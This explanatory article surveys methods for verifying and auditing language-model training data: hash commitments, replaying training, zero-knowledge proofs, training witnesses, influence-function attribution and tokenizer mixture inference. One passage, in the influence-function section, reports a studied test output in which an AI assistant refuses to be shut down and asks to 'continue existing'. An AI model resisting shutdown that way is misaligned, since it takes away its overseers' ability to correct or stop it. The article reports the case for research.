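The developer first needs a commitment, which fixes the dataset without revealing it. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short code. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the codes in pairs, and repeats this until a single code, the root, is left. Publishing the root commits the developer to the whole dataset. To show later that the dataset contained a certain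 document, the developer supplies the document and the other codes needed to recompute the root, about 30 for a billion documents.

The match has to be exact. If the developer's copy of a novel differs from the author's by one comma, the two copies will have different codes, and a search for the author's code will not find the developer's copy.

A commitment shows that the developer has not altered the list since publishing the root. It does not show that the model trained on the list. Choi and colleagues connect the two through the seed, the number that determines a model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the documents. They calculate the seed from the data:

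s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and ∘ joins the codes end to end. The number r lets the developer repeat an experiment with a different seed. If the developer alters a single document in the declared dataset, the formula gives different starting weights and a different order, which do not match the actual training run.

### Replaying part of the training

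During training, developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The verifier can load one checkpoint, train it on the data declared for the next segment, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The two will not match exactly, because runs differ slightly even on the same hardware. The verifier therefore calculates an error by dividing the distance between the replayed and reported weights by the average distance the weights moved in the original segment and the replay. If the weights moved about 10 units and the replay ends 0.1 units from the reported checkpoint, the error is about 1%.

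Replaying a whole training run takes about as much computation as the original training did. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), which describes a way to make the replay match the original, reports one comparison in which training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5. Choi and colleagues note that a government checking every model this way would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

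The alternative is to replay a sample of the training. The main experiment by Choi and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. If a developer had falsified one segment, a verifier who replayed two at random would have an 11% chance of picking it, so a test that needs less compute and covers every segment is useful.

### The trace of recent training

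The cheaper test relies on brief overfitting. Just after a model trains on a document, its loss on that document is unusually low compared with its loss on similar text. The effect then fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it as follows:

M(d, W) = (average loss of checkpoint W on held-out documents) − (loss of W on document d)

Suppose a checkpoint has a loss of 3.2 on both the held-out documents and a declared one, so M is zero. At the next checkpoint, the held-out loss is 3.1 and the declared document's loss is 2.9, so M has risen to 0.2. If the documents declared for the segment between those checkpoints show such a jump on average, the model probably trained on them during that segment. In the GPT-2 experiment, M for a segment's documents was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end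 of training.

This is much easier than ordinary membership inference because the verifier has the checkpoints from just before and just after the supposed training and can average over many documents.

The verifier can also use these measurements to estimate the most declared data the developer could have skipped. It first finds the change in M that 10% of the held-out documents fall below. If the developer skipped every declared document in a segment, about 10% of those documents should also fall below that level. If only 1% do, the developer skipped at most about a tenth of them. Running these tests on 1% of the data takes 1.3% as much computation as the original training run, not counting any replays.

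These tests can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. When Choi and colleagues added GitHub code equal to 5% of the segment's data to one segment of the GPT-2 run, the overfitting test showed no difference. However, the weights moved unusually far in that segment, which would prompt a verifier to replay it, and the replay exposed the discrepancy. A modest addition confined to a few segments could still escape detection, and the researchers say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training, because the data doesn't exist in advance.

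### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer who will not show anyone the data could use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a computation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it describes as the first such proof for deep-learning training. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the usual ingredients. For a training step, they fit together like this:

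1. The developer commits to the data and the current weights.
2. A program rewrites the training step as equations in modular arithmetic. Functions that are awkward to express this way become lookups in a table of permitted inputs and outputs.
3. The developer computes every intermediate value in the step and commits to those too.
4. The verifier tests the equations with random challenges. Most of the work in a neural network consists of long sums, and each round of challenges halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a false total has a negligible chance of surviving them all.

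Checking a proof takes seconds or less, but producing one is very slow.

| What the developer proves | Model | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training step | Small image classifier (VGG-11) | About 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues, on an earlier system |
| A whole training run, 150 passes through the data | VGG-11 | 118,671 hours (estimate) | Tan, Gascón and colleagues |
| One step of training an adapter | Language models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes | Xia and colleagues, on an earlier system |
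| The loss on 512 tokens | Language model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations | Liang and colleagues |

The estimate of 118,671 hours, about 13.5 years, comes from Tan, Gascón and colleagues' *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026). They propose a narrower proof that takes 89 minutes, but it concerns how well a model is likely to handle new data and does not retrace the training.

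For adapters, proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. If pretraining had the same overhead, a 30-day run would need about 82 years of proving on the same hardware. Memory is another obstacle. According to Xia and colleagues, the proof of one adapter step for a model with 7 billion weights uses 2.9 terabytes in total, and fits on a single graphics processor only because the program handles one layer at a time.

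*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by proving only what the finished model does. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. The proof does not cover the training data, but it could let the developer of a closed model give the novelist a trustworthy loss on her own book without releasing the weights. She would then have one of the figures she needs for membership inference, though the uncertainty of that method would remain.

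### Training Witnesses

A proposal from September 2026 has a much lower cost. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, keep a tamper-evident log while the model trains:

1. At each update to the weights, a program records hashes of the data and of the optimiser's state, the running figures that the training program uses to calculate the next update.
2. It also records a sketch of the weights before and after the update. To make the sketch, it combines the weights along fixed random directions and hashes the results. Any tampering that leaves the sketch unchanged has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to detect.
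3. The program signs the record and links it to the previous one by a hash, so that changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain.
4. It picks about 1% of the updates at random, replays them on the developer's machines and checks the results.

With the system running, training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Liu and Sharma measured this on two processors that spent part of their time exchanging data, so some of the extra work could be done during the exchanges. When they inserted, removed or substituted training text, the system almost always detected changes large enough to deliberately alter a model's behaviour, including the additions that the overfitting test misses.

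A single novel is harder to catch. A 100,000-word book is about 133,000 tokens, or 65 sequences of 2,048 tokens. If each sequence goes into a different update and the system replays 1% of updates, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶⁵, or 48%. Seven copies of the book, with every sequence in a different update, would raise the chance to 99%. But in the experiment by Choi and colleagues, each GPT-2 update used 491,520 tokens, so a whole novel could fit into one update. The chance of catching it would then be 1%.

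The guarantees also depend on what the verifier can access. A verifier with the training data and the weights can confirm whether the developer used a given document. A verifier with only the weights can check only that a given text was not in the data. Liu and Sharma offer no guarantee for models available only through an online interface, which is how most people use the largest commercial models.

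The fast version also relies on a disguised program on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate this program. This assumption is a weaker basis for trust than a mathematical proof, and a developer with a lot at stake would have reason to attack the program.

### What the proofs take on trust

A proof that a model was trained on declared data may not rule out other data. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) presents a method in which an authority such as a hospital signs a dataset, and the developer proves that a model is bound to it without proving each training step. The guarantee is described in the paper as showing that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to that dataset, but the model could have trained on other data too.

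Proving every update from a known starting point would close this gap, because each change in the weights would have to come from the committed data. But when the starting point is an existing model, the proof covers only the later training. The European rules for fine-tuned models have the same limitation.

Even a complete proof doesn't show that the developer has described the data truthfully. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) commit the developer to a list of sources, licences, processing steps and quotas, and prove that fine-tuning kept to the quotas. Their method takes 17 to 31 seconds per step and could confirm some of the information about how data was mixed that the European form leaves out. But if the developer lists a pirated book as licensed, the proof will still be valid. Tan, Gascón and colleagues assume that the committed dataset is authentic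 and note that existing work on proofs of training does the same.

No authority can vouch for the whole web by signing it, as a hospital can for its own records. Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, makes the problem harder. A developer could honestly declare and prove that a model trained only on text from another model. If that other model had learned from a novel, the proof would still be correct, even though the novel appeared nowhere in the dataset.

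## Tracing an output back to documents

Tracing an output back to documents can mean finding which documents contain the same text, or which documents caused the model to produce it. A search of the corpus is enough to find matching text. Finding causes is harder, because they depend on what the model would have produced if its training data had been different. For example, proof that a novel was in the training data doesn't show whether it affected a particular answer. Estimating how training documents affected an output is called attribution.

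### Searching 4.6 trillion tokens

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the first tool that searches a model's entire multi-trillion-token training data while the user waits. The tool works with the OLMo models on Ai2's website. For the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B, the index covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training.

The index is a suffix array, which lists every token position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list. If the phrase is not in the corpus, one of the two entries on either side of where it would have been shares the longest possible opening with it. One lookup from each position in the model's response therefore finds the longest match that starts at that position.

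The program uses these lookups as follows:

1. It finds every span of the response that appears word for word in the training data. A span cannot continue past the end of a sentence or line, or start or stop in the middle of a word. The program drops any span that lies inside a longer one.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of each span's tokens in the training data, and keeps the spans with the lowest products. It keeps one span for every 20 tokens of the response.
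3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and merges extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that rewards documents for sharing words with the query, especially rare ones. The query is the user's prompt plus the model's response.

The second step favours long spans and unusual words. The frequencies of five tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus multiply to 10⁻¹⁰, while those of three tokens that each appear once in a million tokens multiply to 10⁻¹⁸, so a short name can outrank a longer stock phrase. The developers also tried keeping the longest spans, but got less relevant documents.

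The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on 98 conversations, with an average response of 458 tokens. On a relevance scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o rated the top document 1.82 and the top five 1.50.

In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. In another, OLMo solved a competition problem, and the tool found a line from its solution, calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, in the post-training data. OLMo may have learned the story's phrase from another text, though, and a model that can do the calculation would write the same line without having seen it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or as evidence that it is true. The search also misses any document that influenced the output without sharing its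 wording, such as a translation.

### Removing a document and retraining

The usual definition of a cause extends counterfactual memorisation from a document's own text to any output. Let f be a measure of the output, such as the log probability that the model generates it. The effect of document z is the difference in f between a model trained with z and one trained without it.

Retraining the model enough times to measure each document's effect on an output would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect from the finished model using influence functions, a statistical method from the 1970s. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

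The derivation starts from weights θ that minimise the average loss over N documents. Giving document z a little extra weight ε in that average moves the minimum slightly:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The document's gradient, ∇L(z), lists how much the loss on z would change with a small increase in each of the model's weights. H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which describes how quickly the slope of the average loss changes as the weights move. Its inverse turns a push on the weights into a distance. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small push moves them a long way, and where it curves steeply, they barely move. Multiplying by the output's gradient, ∇f, gives the influence of the document on the output:

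I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Deleting the document means setting ε to −1/N, so the predicted change in f is −I(z)/N.

We can try this out on a model with one weight, p, the probability of "she" rather than "he" after some phrase. The corpus has ten documents, three with "she" and seven with "he", so training sets p to 0.3. We want to find the influence of one "she" document on p.

- The output's gradient is 1, because f is simply p.
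- The loss on a "she" document is −log p, so its gradient is −1/p, or −3.33.
- The curvature is 0.3/p² + 0.7/(1 − p)², which is 4.76 when p is 0.3. Its inverse is 0.21.

The influence is −1 × 0.21 × (−3.33) = 0.7. Deleting the document should therefore lower p by 0.07, to 0.23. Retraining on the other nine documents gives 2/9, or 0.222.

| Documents deleted | Estimated p | p after retraining |
|---|---|---|
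| One "she" document of 10 | 0.230 | 0.222 |
| One "he" document of 10 | 0.330 | 0.333 |
| All three "she" documents of 10 | 0.090 | 0 |
| One "she" document of 1,000 (300 "she", 700 "he") | 0.2993 | 0.2993 |

The estimate is very accurate for one document in a large corpus but poor for a whole group, because the effect of deleting a group is not the sum of the effects of deleting each document. The last row also shows a weakness in the definition, since a document can have a tiny effect just because many others contain the same information. Deleting any one of the 300 "she" documents changes almost nothing, although together they are the only reason the model ever produces the word.

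### From one weight to billions

Some of the formula's assumptions don't hold for language models. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and many different sets of weights may fit the data equally well, so H may have no usable inverse. Grosse and colleagues replaced H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the model's outputs as changing linearly with the weights. They also added a small constant, called damping, to the matrix's diagonal so that it has an inverse.

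With these repairs, the formula now approximates what would happen if the finished model trained a little on the document while a penalty kept its weights and outputs close to their present values. This differs from retraining the model from scratch without the document. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the modified target, but they did not check whether that target matches what happens in training. They expect the method to miss some effects, such as a document's role in forming a new mechanism inside the model.

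The size of the matrix is another problem. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have 49 billion billion entries. An approximation called K-FAC treats each layer as independent of the others and builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices, one describing the values that enter the layer and the other describing the gradients at its output. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs, this reduces about 4 million billion entries to 272 million. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each. Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another.

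The auditor still needs a gradient for every document. Ranking a corpus for a single output takes about as much computation as pretraining did, according to *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), which therefore scored only a sample. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used a method called TrackStar, which compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers by combining its entries at random. The auditor can save these compressed gradients and reuse them for any output. The paper scored all 365 million passages in the 160-billion-token corpus of an 8-billion-weight model. TrackStar also scales every gradient to the same length, because otherwise a few documents with very large gradients appear at the top of every list.

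Better software has since extended the calculation to larger models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used four graphics processors to run several methods on a model with 110 billion weights. But each run covered 512 short training sequences, far fewer than a full corpus contains.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that show a method

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many documents, so typical outputs did not come from a handful of memorised passages. The links between documents and outputs were more abstract in larger models. In one test output, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and asks to "continue existing". For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential documents included a news article about a government with "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, they included a science-fiction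 scene with a spaceship's computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

Ruis and colleagues used the same method to compare how models answer factual questions with how they do simple mathematics. They took two models from the company Cohere and asked each one 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. For every answer, they ranked the same 5 million documents, a 2.5-billion-token sample of the pretraining data.

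| What the top-ranked documents contained | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a factual question (top 500) | 55% of questions | 30% of questions |
| The answer to a reasoning question (top 500) | 7.4% of questions | None |
| A method for calculating a slope (top 100) | 16 of 20 slope questions | All 20 |

Documents that were influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for others with different numbers, but this was not generally true of the factual questions. Code was heavily over-represented among the influential documents for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models were applying procedures learned from worked examples rather than looking up stored answers. The sample did contain some of the answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents outside the 500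 most influential.

The main weakness is still the sample, which Ruis and colleagues acknowledge may have missed rare documents that the models relied on. They think this is unlikely, partly because similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning mostly did not show the same pattern. They also removed high-scoring documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained, which lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. They could not run this test on pretraining data, so the title's claim that procedural knowledge "drives" reasoning is stronger than the evidence.

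Later work has complicated the factual half of the result more than the reasoning half. Chang and colleagues found that many influential passages did not state the fact in question, and some just made a common name or a type of answer more likely. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training a model on abstract, algorithmic data first improves its later training on language, code and mathematics. This fits the idea that models can learn procedures separately from facts, but the abstract data is quite different from the web pages with formulas and code that Ruis and colleagues found.

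### Tests with a known answer

To test whether attribution picks the right documents, researchers need cases where they know the answer. In October 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues created some in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by fine-tuning a 4-billion-weight model on invented facts. One task taught the model new functions, each of which always returns the same value. Because the functions were new, the model could have learned about them only from the researchers' documents. For a question about one function, the attribution method ranked all the documents, and the researchers counted how many of the N documents about that function were in the top N.

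When each function had one document, EK-FAC found 70% of the documents, and TRAK, another method based on compressed gradients, found about 90%. With 50 documents per function, EK-FAC found 45% and TRAK under 10%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero. On a harder task, in which the model learned rules for sorting objects, none of the gradient methods found more than 32%. Keyword search with BM25 did well in all of these tests.

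Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss function. For a token with probability p, the gradient of the ordinary loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). If the model has learned a fact well enough to give the crucial token a probability of 0.99, the ordinary gradient is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The words that taught the model the fact then barely count towards the document's score, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further.

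They therefore switched to log-odds gradients and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test of the simplest method, which multiplies gradients without a curvature matrix, both changes together raised the share of correct documents from 1% to 100%. Either change alone gave no more than 35%.

The improvement also appeared on an existing benchmark of real facts, when the model was retrained without the documents each method ranked highest. Switching to log-odds increased the resulting fall in accuracy from 8% to 40% with TRAK, and making both changes increased it from 30% to 46% with EK-FAC. This is good evidence that the revised scores better reflect which documents caused an output. But the tests used fine-tuning and one-token answers, and an auditor without an answer key would have to guess how many tokens to count.

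In November, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested whether influence functions can find the pretraining sentences behind a model's output (*Under the Influence*, 2026). They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the cases that only the model trained on all the sentences got right, and checked whether influence functions would find the removed sentences. To isolate the pattern, they ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct example and on an incorrect one.

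For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. The highest figure was 30% for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself" and 35% for facts. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might be relevant to the reflexive.

The results for facts fit poorly with the idea that a model learns a fact from sentences that state it. In the models trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. Some of this came from the method, because scaling every gradient to the same length gave too much weight to fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." But removing the supporting sentences had also lowered the models' accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, so either the filter missed some evidence or the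 models could reach the answers in other ways.

Open-ended writing has no answer key. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) notes that a generated passage may combine facts, style and structure from many sources. The paper checked its results by full retraining for only four passages.

### Why keyword search sometimes wins

BM25 does not use the model, so it cannot detect what the model learned from a document. Even so, *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), which used BM25 as a baseline, reported that it did better than the gradient method at finding the sources of facts a model had learned in fine-tuning. But Yu and colleagues report that BM25 did worse than gradient methods in *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark that concludes that no method is best at every task. They point out that the benchmarks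 differ in their data, questions and tasks all at once, so comparing the results cannot show why they conflict.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Chang and colleagues tested 5,415 facts and found that BM25 was better at locating passages that state a fact, while TrackStar was better at locating passages that affect the model. They measured the effect by training the finished model for one more step on each passage and recording the change in the probability of the answer. The two kinds of passage overlapped more in larger models and in models trained for longer.

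The wording of the test also affects the results. Yu and colleagues' invented functions had unique names, which are ideal search terms. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, BM25 found reflexives perfectly, probably because words like "himself" are easy to search for. It did worse on facts. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the two countries as search terms, so any sentence about France scores well.

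An auditor's list of influential documents depends on the attribution method. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks. Methods that use different information, such as gradients, keywords or the model's internal activity, generally produced training data rankings that agreed little, and how much they agreed varied with the task.

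### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model, while trajectory-based methods follow a document's effect from the training step in which the model saw it to the end of the run. In a model with one weight, each later step multiplies a small disturbance by 1 − (learning rate × curvature), so the disturbance can shrink or grow. The learning rate sets how far the weight moves in one step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, 80% of the disturbance survives each step and about 11% remains after ten.

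This avoids the assumption that training reached a minimum, but it requires an accurate model of the training procedure. In May 2026, Deng, Hu and colleagues showed in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that existing methods assumed plain gradient descent, whereas most developers use AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. They derived a version for AdamW and compared the estimates from both versions with the true effects, which they measured by leaving an example out of one training step and rerunning the rest of training. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and true effects, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly.

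| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Allowing for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error comes from treating each training step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining. Pretraining takes many steps, so estimates are probably least reliable for documents the model saw early.

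### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

An influence score predicts how a model would change if a document counted for more or less in training. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They wanted to change how often each model declines to answer questions that have no answer. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that should most encourage declining ("helpful") and those that should most discourage it ("harmful"). One helpful example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declined. The researchers then changed 2.5% of the examples and retrained the models.

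Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and did not reliably work better than the same change to random examples. Rewriting the responses worked much better. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when the new responses gave an answer. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

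They repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests, using OLMo 2 7B. The unmodified model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a safety test where higher scores are better.

| Change to the selected examples | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
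| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the "helpful" examples should have raised the test score but lowered it slightly, and doubling the weight of the "harmful" ones raised it. Only rewriting the examples to comply had a large effect on this test. The attribution scores identified examples relevant to the behaviour but did not predict what the original examples contributed to it. An auditor who uses such scores to blame a document or pay its author would be relying on that prediction.

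Scoring whole documents may be part of the problem. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) discusses a 2025 study in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to look for the sources of toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Some documents had scored highly because they shared ordinary function words with the toxic outputs, or because harmless text contained a single odd word. When Coalson and colleagues corrected for this and penalised small clusters of tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

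## How often something appears in the data, and what the model makes of it

Deleting one of 300 documents that say the same thing barely changes a model, but the number of such documents can change it a lot. How often something appears in the corpus affects a model's internal numbers as well as its answers. Researchers could measure this effect even in word vectors, which came before large language models.

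### Word vectors and the share of women in a job

A word vector is a fixed list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word. Programs such as GloVe compute the vectors from a table of how often each pair of words occurs close together in a corpus, so words that occur near the same other words get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

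Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used this measure in *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases* (2017). To score the gender association of a word w, they took a set A of female words and a set B of male words:

s(w) = (average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B) / (standard deviation of the cosines over A and B together)

A positive score means that the word is closer to the female words. Here are three jobs with invented cosines and only two words in each set:

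| Job | she | woman | he | man | Difference of averages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| cook | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| engineer | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −1.66 |

One study scored job names by how strongly their word vectors, computed from a large crawl of the web, were associated with women. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each job in US labour statistics.

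This comparison relates the vectors directly to the workforce and leaves out the corpus. A correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so it would still be 0.90 if every score were twice as large. The vectors clearly reflect which jobs employ more women, but the result can't show whether they exaggerate the differences.

### When a relation becomes linear

Word vectors also contain some facts. Subtracting the vector for France from the one for Paris, then adding the one for Spain, gives a vector close to the one for Madrid. This arithmetic works for some relations and fails for others, and later research linked the difference to word frequency. Merullo, Smith and colleagues looked for a similar link in large models (*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, 2025).

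A large model has no fixed vector for a name, because its numbers for the name change from layer to layer and with the surrounding text. Suppose it reads "Miles Davis plays the" and predicts "trumpet". Call its numbers for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer s, and its numbers in the last layer, just before the prediction, o. Many layers of complicated calculation lie between the two. The researchers replaced them all with one linear formula:

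o ≈ W s + b

They estimated the grid of numbers W and the list b from eight examples of the relation, then applied the same formula to every other musician. To test the formula, they used it to edit the model's numbers for Miles Davis to try to make the model predict "guitar". The causality score is the share of such edits that work. A high score means the formula captures how the model gets from musicians to instruments.

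The researchers tested 25 factual relations, such as countries and their capitals, in two early OLMo models and in GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion weights. For OLMo, they counted how often both halves of each fact occurred in the same training sequence, across 2 trillion tokens of training data. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo, the correlation between this count and the causality score was 0.82. The correlation was 0.66 when they counted only the first half of each fact, and 0.59 when they counted only the second half.

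Causality scores averaged more than 0.9 once the two halves had occurred together about 1,000 times for the larger OLMo, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for an OLMo with 1 billion weights. Relations that passed these thresholds early in training already had high scores, so the number of occurrences seems to matter more than the stage of training.

However, a model can know a fact without representing it linearly. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, and the causality score was 44%. Yet after a few worked examples in the prompt, the larger OLMo named the right constellation 84% of the time. The study did not vary the counts experimentally, so common relations may be more linear partly for other reasons.

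### Estimating the counts from the model

An auditor with a model's weights but not its corpus could try to use this link to estimate how often something appeared in the corpus. Merullo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to OLMo, where they knew the counts, and used it to estimate how often names occurred in GPT-J's training data. Its inputs included how well the linear formula worked for each fact. About 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when the inputs were only the language model's probabilities and accuracy, and 31% for guessing the average every time. When they fitted the statistical model to GPT-J and used it on OLMo, the figures were 49%, 41% and 41%.

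| Name | Fact used for the estimate | Estimated count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Menangle Park is there | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 |
| Portuguese | Language of Brazil | 845,406 | 561,005 |
| Princess Diana | Mother of Prince William | 5,826 | 27,094 |
| Princess Diana | Mother of Prince Harry | 131 | 27,094 |
| Boötes | Constellation of Arcturus | 974,550 | 2,817 |

The two estimates for Princess Diana differ by a factor of 44, even though they are for the same name in the same corpus. The method might show that a developer used a lot of material on some subject, but an auditor would need a far more precise one to determine whether women make up 20% or 30% of the mentions of an occupation.

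### The data mix in a tokenizer

For broad categories such as languages, the tokenizer gives much better estimates. Developers often publish it even when the model is closed, so that customers can work out what a request will cost. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a way to calculate the mix of a tokenizer's training data from the order of its rules.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The program that builds one starts by splitting sample text into single bytes, which for English means single characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbours, say "t" and "h", adds the rule "merge t and h" to a list, and applies the rule throughout the text. Then it counts the pairs again and repeats the process, tens of thousands of times. The finished list of rules also records which pair was the most frequent at each step.

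Suppose a developer built a tokenizer from English prose and program code, and an auditor wants to know the share of code, x. In her own samples, the auditor counts these pairs per thousand:

| Pair | English prose | Code |
|---|---|---|
| t, h | 30 | 10 |
| semicolon, line break | 0 | 40 |
| i, n | 20 | 10 |

If the first rule merges "t" and "h", that pair was at least as frequent in the developer's mix as the semicolon and line break. So 30(1 − x) + 10x ≥ 40x, and x is at most 50%. If the second rule merges the semicolon and line break, that pair was at least as frequent as "i" and "n". So 40x ≥ 20(1 − x) + 10x, and x is at least 40%. Together, the two rules put the share of code between 40% and 50%, and each further rule can narrow that range.

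With real data, the auditor's samples differ a little from the developer's, and some of the inequalities contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues therefore use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the proportions that violate the inequalities least in total.

They tested this on tokenizers they had built from known mixes. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. With five kinds of mostly English material, such as books, web pages and academic papers, it was about 1.3 points, because these share much of their vocabulary. Poorly matched samples also increased the error, which rose from 0.015 points to 1.7 when the tokenizers came from web pages in ten languages but the samples came from Wikipedia.

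Code made up an estimated 63% of the data used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 58% for the tokenizer used by the first two generations of Claude. Text in languages other than English made up an estimated 3% for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 39% for GPT-4o's. None of these models is current, and Anthropic did not publish Claude 3's tokenizer.

The bigger limitation is that a developer can build the tokenizer from different data than the model. Meta reported that the first Llama's pretraining data was about 82% web pages and 4.5% books, but the estimates for its tokenizer's data were 11% and 23%. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's begins with 100,000 rules copied from GPT-3.5's. The first OLMo models used a tokenizer that another group had built from the Pile, so applying the method to them would estimate the makeup of that group's data rather than OLMo's.

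### How many documents it takes to recall a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues made the best-known measurement of how frequency affects answers. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

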